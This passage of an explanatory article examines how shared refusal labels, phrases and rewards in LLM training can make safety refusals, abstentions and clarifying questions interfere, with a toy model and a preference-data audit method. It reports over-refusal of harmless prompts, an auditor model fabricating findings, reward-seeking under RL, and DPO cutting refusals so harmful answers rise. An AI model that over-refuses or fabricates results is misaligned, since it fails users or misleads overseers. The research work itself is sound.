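# Training language models to decline from uncertainty and from objection with the same signal

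## Why models decline, and what it means to train every reason the same way

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not do everything people ask. Non-compliance is any response that does not carry out the request as given, whether the model asks a question back, admits that it does not know, or refuses outright. Developers train models to respond in these ways, and they often treat all of them as "refusal", with one label, one stock phrase and one reward. Training a model to turn down harmful requests more often might therefore also make it give up on questions it could have answered, or stop asking for details it needs. Interference is an unintended change in one kind of non-compliance caused by training another.

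One user asks a model to summarise an attached contract but forgets to attach it. Another asks who ran the post office in a small Welsh village in 1911. A third asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. A model can reply to all three with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", which is not exactly false in any of these cases but doesn't explain why the model is declining. The first user might conclude that the model cannot read contracts, or that contracts are off limits. They need a reply that points out the missing file and asks for it, so that they can attach it and get their summary. The second needs a plain "I don't know", ideally with a pointer to a county archive. The third should get a refusal which makes clear that the request itself is the problem, since otherwise they may well reword it and try again.

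OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out publicly how the company wants its models to behave, prescribes different replies for different reasons to decline. A model that cannot follow an instruction should say so and carry on with the rest of the task. If it has no good guess at an answer, it should say something like "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". When asked for the MD5 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the word "gremlin", for instance, it should admit that it is unsure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. For prohibited content, it should usually explain briefly why a full answer isn't allowed and then help as far as is safe. If a user states an illicit purpose outright, it should simply refuse.

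### Two families of reasons

Uncertainty-driven non-compliance happens because the request is ambiguous or incomplete, or because the model lacks the knowledge or ability to meet it. The model can respond with a clarifying question, which asks the user for what the task needs; an abstention, which declines because the model does not know the answer or the question has no determinate answer; or a capability statement, which says that the model lacks the necessary tool, input type or skill. Objection-driven non-compliance happens because the model judges that it should not do what the user asks, on grounds of safety, ethics, law or policy. It usually takes the form of a safety refusal.

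A file, a search tool or a better model can remove the uncertainty, and the model should then comply, but none of these removes an objection. When the model is uncertain, the value of declining also depends on how likely it is to be right. OpenAI ranks the outcomes for a factual question, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Declining is therefore better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one. This ranking doesn't work for a request for a nerve agent recipe, because an accurate answer is the worst outcome.

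In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They built a taxonomy of 16 categories from earlier literature and from refusals in public training data. Fourteen are reasons for declining, six of them "should not" and eight "cannot". One of the other two covers responses that are not refusals, and the other is an exception for tasks such as translation, where the model only transforms text the user supplied.

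Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, divide the ground in three. They use "abstention" in a wider sense, for any refusal to answer, and trace it to the query, to the model's knowledge or to human values. Their scheme splits the uncertainty family according to whether the trouble lies in the question or in the model. That matters in practice, because a user can often repair an unclear question and can do little about a gap in what the model knows. By their definitions, the two schemes mostly line up:

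| Family in von Recum and colleagues | Reason | Example request | Closest perspective in Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should not | Chain of command | The full text of a book, against the developer's instructions | No clear place |
| Should not | Legal compliance | Tips for getting away with shoplifting | Human values |
| Should not | Information hazards | How to create a dangerous virus | Human values |
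| Should not | Intellectual property | The lyrics of a protected song | Human values |
| Should not | Privacy | A mayor's personal phone number | Human values |
| Should not | Content not safe for work | A sexually explicit story | Human values |
| Cannot | Modalities | A drawing of a cat, from a text-only model | Model knowledge |
| Cannot | Skill level | 987654 multiplied by 123456 | Model knowledge |
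| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | The winner of a championship held after training | Model knowledge |
| Cannot | Training data limits | The exact model number of a particular laptop | Model knowledge |
| Cannot | Unknown information | The colour of Alexander the Great's eyes | Query |
| Cannot | Missing context | The nearest restaurant, with no location | Query |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | The date of the unicorn invasion | Query |
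| Cannot | Missing identity | The model's favourite colour | Human values |

The two papers classify the question about the model's favourite colour differently. Von Recum and colleagues say the model cannot answer because it has no preferences. Wen and colleagues put requests for personal opinions under human values, next to safety and privacy, because asking for one treats the model as a person. A team that collected "human values" examples to train safety refusals would include these harmless questions along with the virus request.

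The multiplication example is out of date, since a model with a calculator can now do the multiplication easily. Whenever a model gains a tool or a skill, its developer has to train away its old claims that it can't do the task, and will want to do so without weakening its safety refusals.

Wen and colleagues also express their scheme as a formula. One function, *a(x)*, rates how answerable a request *x* is. A second, *c(x, y)*, gives the model's confidence in a possible response *y*, and a third, *h(x, y)*, rates how well the request and response accord with human values. Each runs from 0 to 1. The refusal function *r(x, y)* equals 1, meaning full abstention, if any of them is 0, and it equals 0 only when all of them are 1. For all other cases, the system's designer picks a rule, such as a weighted average or a threshold. Because *r* combines the three ratings into a single number, a developer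 who keeps only *r* can no longer tell a hopelessly vague request from a dangerous one.

### Requests with more than one problem

Some requests belong to both families. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a text-only model for a graphic image. The model cannot draw, and its content policy would forbid the picture even if it could. Giving only one of these reasons misleads the user. If the model mentions only that it cannot draw, the user may turn to an image generator, thinking the request was otherwise acceptable. A reply that mentions only the policy may lead the user to ask for a tamer picture, which the model cannot draw either.

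Reasons also overlap within a family. A model asked for a video that shows π to 10<sup>30</sup> digits, one digit per frame, lacks both the output format and the skill to make it. Von Recum and colleagues concluded that no intuitive set of categories could be mutually exclusive, and they let annotators attach several labels to one refusal. The annotators used more than one label for over a quarter of the 8,650 examples they reviewed. Separating the reasons therefore doesn't require assigning each request a single reason.

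### What preference training records

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of documents. They then fine-tune it on example requests paired with good responses, and many go on to preference training. For a given prompt, they take two responses, and a person or another model marks one as better. They use many of these preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, so that the preferred response in a pair tends to score higher. In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

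Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one.

A preference pair records which response was better but not why. For the shoplifting prompt, an annotator might prefer "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to a list of tips. For the village post office, the same annotator might prefer the same sentence to an invented name. Both choices are defensible, but because the preferred response is identical, only the prompts distinguish a request that is dangerous to answer from one the model doesn't know the answer to. A model may still learn the distinction from the prompts. Outsiders can seldom check how often developers rely on this, because the training datasets remain largely proprietary, as von Recum and colleagues point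 out.

### Four places where the signal can be shared

A shared signal is a training data label, stock phrase in the response, reward or evaluation metric that treats all non-compliance as one behaviour. A developer can separate the reasons for declining in one of these while merging them in another.

The label is the easiest part of the training signal to see. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) use "refusal messages" to cover responses to ill-posed questions, requests for help with illegal acts and questions beyond the model's knowledge. During training they put a special marker in front of each of these responses. In one version every refusal gets the same marker, and in another each of five categories of request gets its own. The data can be the same in both versions, but only the second marks which kind of refusal each example is.

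Developers have had a decent reason to use the same wording for different kinds of refusal. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow written specifications, reproduces guidance under which a refusal should normally be a brief apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply", so a model that objects to a request says it is unable to fulfil it. OpenAI's current guidance accepts "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" and marks down "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" because the second might sound judgemental. "Can't" is more tactful than "won't", but a model also needs the word when it really is unable to do something, such as draw a picture.

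Newer models give reasons more often. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the reason given in each non-compliant response. About 70% appealed to ethics, 6% to policy and 1% to a lack of capacity, while 23% gave no reason. For GPT-4o, one of the older models tested, 92% gave no reason. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0 to 4% by early 2026. The stock apology is disappearing, at least for harmful prompts, the only kind the study tested. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Refusals without a reason are also harder to label. Von Recum and colleagues report that annotators had to infer the reason from the request and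 often disagreed.

Responses can receive the same reward even when their labels and wording differ. In reinforcement learning, a good clarifying question, an honest abstention and a justified safety refusal all receive a high score, which doesn't distinguish between them. Wen and colleagues warn that preference training can cause excessive abstention if the reward model puts too much weight on safety or if the preference pairs favour abstention. They present this as a risk rather than a measured effect. Because they use "abstention" for declining from either uncertainty or objection, it is unclear whether the excess would be over-refusal, where a model treats a harmless request as harmful, or over-abstention, where it claims ignorance or confusion about something it could have answered.

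Many metrics cannot distinguish those two errors. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts a response as a refusal if it opens with a phrase from a fixed list, which includes "i'm not able" and "it's impossible" as well as "it is not ethical". The label in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) covers any statement that the assistant cannot, will not or is not allowed to do the task. The rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) adds a lack of access or information. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote separate prompt sets for each perspective in Wen and colleagues' survey, but their judge model marked each response only as abstaining or not. That does no harm in their design, because the prompt set already identifies the cause. On a mixed collection of prompts, a higher refusal rate might mean more caution, more candour about ignorance,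 or both.

Refusal labels fit clarifying questions least well. Under the two-way rubric in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a response that "does not provide the information requested by the user" is a refusal. The rule suits its purpose, because human evaluators applied it to prompts that only look harmful and that a model should simply answer. But it would count a request for the file in the forgotten contract example as a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues similarly list a reply that asks for the user's location to find a restaurant among the things a model "cannot" do.

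Yet a clarifying question is the one form of non-compliance that continues the task. Wen and colleagues argue that abstention in general should lead to a search for more information, not end the conversation. A question can even replace an unwarranted objection. When a user wants help with content that makes a competitor look bad, OpenAI wants the model to offer to write about the user's own strengths and ask what they are. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model refuses on the assumption that the user wants to spread falsehoods. The benefit of such a question comes a turn later, when the user replies and the model does the work, so an annotator who compares two single responses has to judge the question before seeing what it leads to.

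## How a single reward could make the behaviours interfere

Developers usually turn preference pairs into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors by paired comparisons. Suppose a reward model gives response *y* to prompt *x* the score *r(x, y)*. Under the formula, the probability that an annotator prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ is σ(Δ). Here Δ = *r(x, y⁺)* − *r(x, y⁻)* is the gap between the two scores, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number into a probability. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

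*L* = −ln σ(Δ).

To lower it, training changes each parameter θ of the reward model by an amount proportional to

(1 − σ(Δ)) × (∂*r(x, y⁺)*/∂θ − ∂*r(x, y⁻)*/∂θ).

The first factor is large when the reward model ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. The second factor is a difference, so anything that adds equally to both scores cancels.

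Suppose every preferred response is a refusal and every rejected one complies. Let one parameter, *b*, add a bonus to any response that declines, and another, *h*, add a bonus only for declining harmful prompts. Every pair in the dataset pushes *b* up. If all the prompts are harmful, the loss depends only on *b* + *h*, so *h* gets the same push. "Declining is good" and "declining harmful requests is good" then fit the data equally well, and training splits the increase between the two parameters.

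The same argument applies to DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write DPO and several related methods as one family of losses. Each loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two responses being compared. If the model has only one way to decline and one way to comply, that gap is the log-odds of declining.

When the rejected response is also a refusal, the bonus for declining cancels, and the pair trains only whatever distinguishes one refusal from the other. Razin and colleagues showed that this can make models refuse less. They had two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in a training set. They marked refusals as better than compliance and used a separate reward model to break ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO on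 the pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but it cut the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama.

DPO only requires the gap between the preferred and rejected responses to widen. When both are refusals, both can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more, and in Razin and colleagues' experiment some of the lost probability went to harmful answers. In a simpler test on a single prompt, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. The refusal rate did not fall when they trained only on the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike, by a measure based on the model's internal representations. Training a model to separate its reasons for declining could fail in the same way, because a pair that prefers "I don't know" to "I can't help with that" also sets one way of declining against another. Razin and colleagues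 did not test such pairs.

### A worked example

A model with three parameters is enough to show how the split between *b* and *h* changes behaviour. Let the log-odds that an assistant declines a request be

*b* + *h* (if the request is harmful) + *u* (if it is unanswerable),

where *b* is the general tendency to decline and "unanswerable" stands in for the whole uncertainty family. The numbers are invented. Set *b* = −3, *h* = 4 and *u* = 3.5. An ordinary request then has log-odds of −3, and the assistant declines it σ(−3) = 5% of the time. An unanswerable request has log-odds of 0.5, which gives 62%, and a harmful one has log-odds of 1, which gives 73%.

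The developer wants more safety and trains only on harmful prompts, always preferring a refusal. This training pushes *b* and *h* equally, so suppose each rises by 1. The assistant now declines 95% of harmful requests. It also declines 82% of unanswerable requests and 12% of ordinary ones, though neither kind appeared in training.

Users complain about the 12% over-refusal rate, so the developer trains on ordinary prompts, with a helpful answer as the preferred response. These prompts are neither harmful nor unanswerable, so only *b* can change. If *b* falls by 1.5, over-refusal drops to 3%, but abstention drops to 50%, below its original level.

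| Stage | *b* | *h* | *u* | Harmful declined | Unanswerable declined | Ordinary declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3 | 4 | 3.5 | 73% | 62% | 5% |
| After training on harmful prompts alone | −2 | 5 | 3.5 | 95% | 82% | 12% |
| After further training on ordinary prompts | −3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 82% | 50% | 3% |
| Mixed training from the start instead | −3 | 6 | 3.5 | 95% | 62% | 5% |

Over the two rounds, refusals of harmful requests rose from 73% to 82%, and refusals of ordinary ones fell from 5% to 3%. But the assistant also went from attempting 38% of the questions it could not answer to attempting half of them. A developer who tracked only safety and over-refusal would see the two improvements and miss the increase in attempts at questions the assistant could not answer.

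In the last row of the table, training starts again from the original values, with ordinary prompts mixed in with the harmful ones in proportions that keep *b* at −3. Harmful requests still reach log-odds of 3, but the whole increase of 2 must now come from *h*, and no other value changes.

At the start of training, it takes between five and six ordinary pairs to offset the effect of one harmful pair on *b*. A harmful pair raises *b* by 1 − σ(1) = 0.27, in units of the learning rate, while an ordinary pair lowers it by only σ(−3) = 0.05, because the assistant already answers nearly all ordinary requests. By the time the assistant declines 95% of harmful requests, the two effects are equal and one ordinary pair is enough. With a fixed one-to-one mix, *b* would rise early in training and come back down later, so a developer who stopped early would still see some interference.

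### Three routes from one reason to another

No single parameter in a real network corresponds to *b*. Interference could come from a general shift in the model's internal state, the stock words that open a refusal, or a reward model that scores the form of a response and neglects how well it fits the prompt.

The general shift is the most literal counterpart of *b*. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) offers indirect evidence for it. The paper compares models' internal activations on the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of random text, before and after fine-tuning on a narrow domain.

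The fine-tuning had left a strong bias even on random text, and adding that bias back into the activations made the model write in a format similar to its training data. Like *b*, this shift doesn't depend on a relevant prompt. Narrow fine-tuning is close to the worst case, however, equivalent to training on harmful prompts alone. Broader training can also affect behaviour outside its own domains. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, beyond the domains used in training. That result did not concern declining in particular, but it makes it less likely that what a model learns about declining stays limited to the prompts used in training.

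Stock opening words could matter because a language model writes one token at a time. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Suppose the model gives the first word of "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" a probability of 5% and each of the six later words 95%, since the sentence is predictable once it has begun. Raising the first word to 50% adds 2.3 to the log-probability of the response, while making the six later words certain adds only 0.3. Training can therefore gain most by making the opening more likely, and the opening is the same whether the model objects or doesn't know.

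Safety training seems to work largely this way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions that had no safety training, and found that their predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. The models without safety training could also appear safe if the experimenters started their responses with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still described this reliance on the first few tokens as common to most safety training methods.

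Models use some of the same words to decline for different reasons. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) lists the ten tokens most typical of refusals in each of two diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Both lists include "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", which can express either inability or objection. They also include words that only an objection would need, such as "harmful" in one and "illegal" and "dangerous" in the other.

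Forcing a model to begin with a refusal phrase can make it refuse harmless prompts. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B had to begin every response with "I cannot comply with that request because...". Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10% to 29% on one benchmark and from 11% to 23.7% on another. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), an agent built on a similar model refused every harmful task in one web-navigation benchmark once its replies began with "I can't", but it also refused too many benign tasks in two others. Neither experiment trained the model to use the opening, so they show that the words can cause mistaken refusals, but not how often training makes this happen. Even with the forced opening, a count based on refusal phrases found no refusal for about 71% of the harmless prompts in *ALIGNBEAM*'s first benchmark, so the prompt still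 strongly influenced what followed. Training on reasons without the stock phrases would further weaken the opening's effect.

A reward model could cause interference one step earlier. If most of the high-scoring responses in its training data are short and apologetic, it may learn to score such responses highly on any prompt. Reinforcement learning would then train the language model to apologise on many prompts. Even if the language model could tell a dangerous question from an obscure one, the reward would do little to make it respond to them differently.

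There is little direct evidence for this route. In the closest parallel, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but they still had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms low. In their best set-up, these harmless targets made up half of the training, and the score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. The harmless targets served the same purpose as the ordinary prompts in the worked example. However, an auditor's report is very different from a refusal, and the scores came from judges and planted behaviours, not from a reward model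 trained on people's preferences.

### Why a shared reward might do no harm

A single reward can teach different behaviours for different prompts. The reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so it can give "I can't help with that" a high score for the shoplifting request and a low one for a recipe. Language models learn to write both poems and computer programs from a single score, and we don't expect getting better at poems to make them worse at programs. A large network has ample capacity to learn one rule for dangerous requests and another for obscure questions.

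The worked example supports this. The interference arose because the training data did not determine the split between *b* and *h*, not because the model lacked capacity. Its three parameters can already produce any combination of rates for harmful, unanswerable and ordinary prompts. If the data included ordinary and unanswerable prompts, each with the right preferred response, a rise in *b* that caused over-refusal would increase the loss, and training would undo it. The order of training would also matter less, because training on each kind of prompt would keep correcting the rate for that kind.

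*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn carry a strong signal of whether the content is harmful. The signal is linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of the activations can detect it. Training can therefore link refusal to a signal of harm that is already present in the model.

A strong harm signal reduces interference even when the training data are badly chosen. Suppose the harm signal has strength *s*, so a harmful prompt adds *s* × *h* to the log-odds. A training step on a harmful prompt that raises *b* by 1 unit then raises *h* by *s* units, so the log-odds go up by 1 + *s*² for harmful prompts and by 1 for all others. In the worked example *s* was 1, and half of the gain carried over to other prompts. If *s* is 3, only a tenth does. Training on harmful prompts alone would still raise refusals of harmful requests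 from 73% to 95%, but abstention would rise only from 62% to 67%, and over-refusal from 5% to 6%. On this view, the worked example is arithmetically correct but exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that a network learns "decline" as easily as "decline if harmful".

### When each side is right

The defence of a shared reward holds if the training data include harmful, unanswerable and ordinary prompts, along with contrast examples that look like the first two but should be answered. Covering every combination of reasons to decline is impractical, because the 14 reasons that von Recum and colleagues list could combine in 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, ways. But if the effects of the reasons add up, as in the worked example, 15 kinds of prompt are enough, one for each reason alone and one with no reason. Combinations need their own examples only where the effects do not add up.

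Each stage of training has to keep this balance, which is harder than achieving it once. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture on how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, describes training that repeats over many rounds, each with newly written and scored responses. A round on safety followed by a round on over-refusal would repeat the two steps of the worked example. Lambert also says that large runs include reinforcement learning across about a million environments. This variety protects abstention only if some of those environments contain questions that the model should not answer.

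Interference is more likely when a developer patches one behaviour at a time, uses little data from the other families, or stops training before the rates have settled. It is also more likely if the network represents harm and unanswerability in overlapping ways. Then even mixed training that keeps *b* constant would not prevent interference, because changing *h* would itself alter how the model treats unanswerable prompts. Adding unanswerable prompts to the mix would remedy this by letting training constrain their rate directly.

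Good coverage can teach a model whether to decline each kind of request, but not how, if the reward treats all ways of declining as equal. If annotators give "I can't help with that" the same score as a request for the forgotten contract, a model could decline the right requests and still leave the user stuck. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because the missing information is about the responses. The defence therefore holds only if the reward depends on how well the response fits the reason for declining, though the reward can still be a single number. A developer who wants a different threshold for each behaviour needs more than such a reward.

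### What happens to traits that pay off widely

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the more general question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The main example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high score and does that.

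An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why variety might have this effect. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that do not. The pattern that earns more reward becomes more common, and a change learned in one environment carries over to similar ones. Training in every environment therefore strengthens a pattern that is useful everywhere, while a trick that suits one task gains little from training on the others. The result depends on the general pattern giving an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as the local tricks. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the strict division of attempts into two types. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* more tentatively suggests the same mechanism as one reason widely applicable patterns might prevail.

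Declining resembles reward-seeking in that a model can do it in response to any prompt, but it does not pay everywhere. In reinforcement learning, the push on the log-odds of declining is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*R*<sub>decline</sub> − *R*<sub>comply</sub>),

where *p* is the current probability of declining and the *R*s are the average rewards for declining and complying. The difference is positive for harmful prompts and negative for ordinary ones. If the training mix contains plenty of both, a blanket habit of declining earns no consistent advantage, whereas checking the reason first does. Variety should then favour the conditional rule that the defenders of a shared reward expect. It might also favour guessing what the grader wants, which would produce the same behaviour for as long as the grader was right.

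The prediction reverses if all the variety is on one side. If the training data contains a thousand kinds of harmful request and nothing else, declining is the simplest strategy that earns reward every time. Adding more kinds of harmful request would strengthen the general habit of declining, even though the dataset would look more diverse. This extends the framework, which van der Weij and colleagues built for reinforcement learning, not for fitting a reward model or for DPO. Testing whether declining spreads this way in practice would require training experiments that change one kind of non-compliance and measure the others.

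## Auditing what a preference dataset teaches about declining

Whether a single reward does harm depends largely on the preference pairs behind it, and a developer can inspect those before training anything. An audit has five steps:

1. Find every response that does not carry out the request, whether annotators preferred or rejected it.
2. From the prompt alone, record which reason for declining was warranted, if any.
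3. From the response alone, record which reason the model stated, if any.
4. Record whether the response won or lost, and what kind of response it was up against.
5. Count how often declining won for each combination of warranted and stated reason.

For the forgotten contract, the warranted reason for declining is missing context, but "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" gives no reason. If a request for the file was preferred to that response, the pair should be counted separately, because both responses decline. Step 2 should cover every prompt in the dataset, because an audit limited to prompts where a response declined will miss those where declining was warranted but neither response declined.

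### Finding the responses

Von Recum and colleagues first searched a small part of some public fine-tuning datasets for refusals, both by hand and with a language model. They converted every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and averaged the embeddings of the known refusals. A language model then checked the best candidates among the examples close to this average. They added the ones that passed to the collection and repeated the search with the enlarged set. The method can find refusals that use none of the usual phrases, but what it finds depends on the starting examples. If those include few clarifying questions, the search will probably find few others.

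Searching for stock phrases is easier and catches a lot. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces a model's refusals back to its training data, "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labelled responses. But the phrase alone doesn't show why the model declined. A keyword detector that treats "I can't" as a safety refusal will also count "I can't open that file". If the developer then decides that annotators rejected too many safety refusals and reverses those labels, the model also learns to favor responses that say it can't open files.

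This error can be large. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model" to find pairs likely to contain a refusal, then labelled 3,500 of the responses by hand. About 59% declined or added a disclaimer, but only 17% refused on ethical grounds. Another 18% refused for technical reasons, and most of the rest attempted the task but mentioned a limitation.

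A better detector doesn't solve this by itself. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a language model judge detected refusals better than keyword matching did, but the judge's instructions grouped apologies, mentions of safety policy and gibberish in the same class. *No for Some, Yes for Others* describes five different reasons its models gave for declining, including a lack of context and inappropriate content, but counts them all with one string match.

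Filtering out refusals can do more damage than miscounting them, because it removes the evidence. Von Recum and colleagues note that some public datasets leave out refusals on purpose so that the resulting models refuse less. A blanket filter also removes honest abstentions and, depending on its phrase list, capability statements and clarifying questions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) shows how uneven the losses can be, although it filtered test results rather than training data. Its phrase list includes both "i do not have" and "it is not appropriate". On a set of medical questions, the filter removed 633 responses from the original Llama-70B model but only 50 from a version trained to sound warmer. The remaining answers alone would not show that the two models declined at very different rates.

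### Identifying the reason

Von Recum and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest a category for each of the 8,650 refusals in their main collection, and one of eight annotators checked each suggestion. Four people then labeled 501 of the examples independently, without seeing the suggestions. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.59, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All four chose the same single category for 27% of the examples, and for 10% they used four or more categories between them.

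That is only moderate agreement, but the researchers deliberately made the sample hard by spreading it evenly over the range of embeddings, which gave unusual examples more weight than they have in ordinary data. Many of the confusions they describe are also between categories in the same family, such as a fact missing from the training data and an event after the knowledge cutoff. An audit that checks only whether the model "cannot" or "should not" comply ought to be more reliable than these scores suggest.

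They also trained classifiers to label refusals, using 104,000 synthetic examples spread evenly over 13 categories. The better classifier matched the annotators' majority choice 52% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. It did about as well as the best large language model they tried, at roughly half a cent per thousand refusals instead of $10. OpenAI's o1 was unsuitable because it often declined the classification task. These were all 2024 systems, and newer models may well do better, but no classifier can identify the stated reason for a refusal when the response doesn't give one.

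Some datasets make this easier because their refusals usually come with explanations. In a sample of 256 examples from one safety-tuning dataset, *Refuse without Refusal* found that an explanation followed most refusals. Von Recum and colleagues' annotators sometimes inferred an unstated reason from the prompt, and in those cases their labels mixed the warranted reason with the stated one. The researchers also defined a function that predicts from the prompt alone whether a refusal should occur, but they left it for others to develop because it requires ethical judgements that vary between cultures and legal systems.

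Their collection contains both "cannot" and "should not" refusals, but it can't show how common each is in public data, because the search favoured refusals similar to those already found and more than half of the examples came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million logged conversations. The collection has no requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has few refusals based on a developer's instructions, since most public datasets lack the system messages that contain them. The researchers thought an unbiased count would need many annotators to label a large random sample, which they considered infeasible.

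Pasch's later study comes closer to such a count. It trained a classifier on the hand-labelled responses, which was 88% accurate on held-out examples, and ran it on almost 100,000 responses from Chatbot Arena, a widely used source of preference data where users compare answers from two models. About 2.7% of the responses were ethical refusals and 3.2% were technical refusals, which include those due to missing information as well as missing abilities. Technical refusals made up slightly more than half of all refusals.

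### Adding the preferences

The six datasets that von Recum and colleagues drew on contain single responses, with no record of what people preferred, so their audit could not go beyond step 3. Pasch had the users' votes and could complete it:

| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
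| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Both kinds of refusal did badly, and ethical ones won half as often as technical ones. An ethical disclaimer did not hurt an answer's win rate, but answers that admitted a technical limitation lost more often than they won. A reward model trained on these votes would probably learn to penalize every kind of refusal and some honest hedging. The table does not show whether each refusal was warranted, though Pasch found that users judged ethical refusals less harshly when the prompt was clearly sensitive. The labels also favor the ethical category, because a response that gave both kinds of reason was counted as ethical.

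In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) audited seven preference datasets without choosing in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. This network breaks each difference down into a few recurring features, which a language model then described in words. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

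HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, rewards objection and penalises uncertainty. Helping with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points, as did expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly. Giving advice without first asking a clarifying question raised it by 7 points. In Chatbot Arena, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Developers often combine such datasets, so one training mix can reward refusal in some examples and penalise it in others.

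The HH-RLHF figures don't prove that the annotators were wrong about uncertainty. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, and a direct answer may have been better for many of the remaining prompts. They worry that a model will learn to avoid uncertainty everywhere, which would fit earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. Annotators may also react more to how a model declines than to whether it should. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of users' reactions to refusals, the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%.

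Unlike some other newer audits, *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses one label for refusals based on safety, policy and capability. It measured how refusals affected users of 15 models by comparing conversations that began with nearly identical prompts, some refused and some answered. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal reduced the chance that users sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. Because of the single label, this effect can't be attributed to any one kind of refusal.

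### What a reward model could wrongly learn

Suppose an audit finds 1,000 pairs in which one response declines and the other complies, and the declining response is preferred for 90% of harmful prompts and 20% of ambiguous ones.

| Prompt | Response that declines | Pairs | Declining won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safety refusal | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Ambiguous | Clarifying question | 50 | 35 | 70% |
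| Ambiguous | Stock refusal | 150 | 5 | 3% |
| Ambiguous | Either of these | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All | Any | 1,000 | 760 | 76% |

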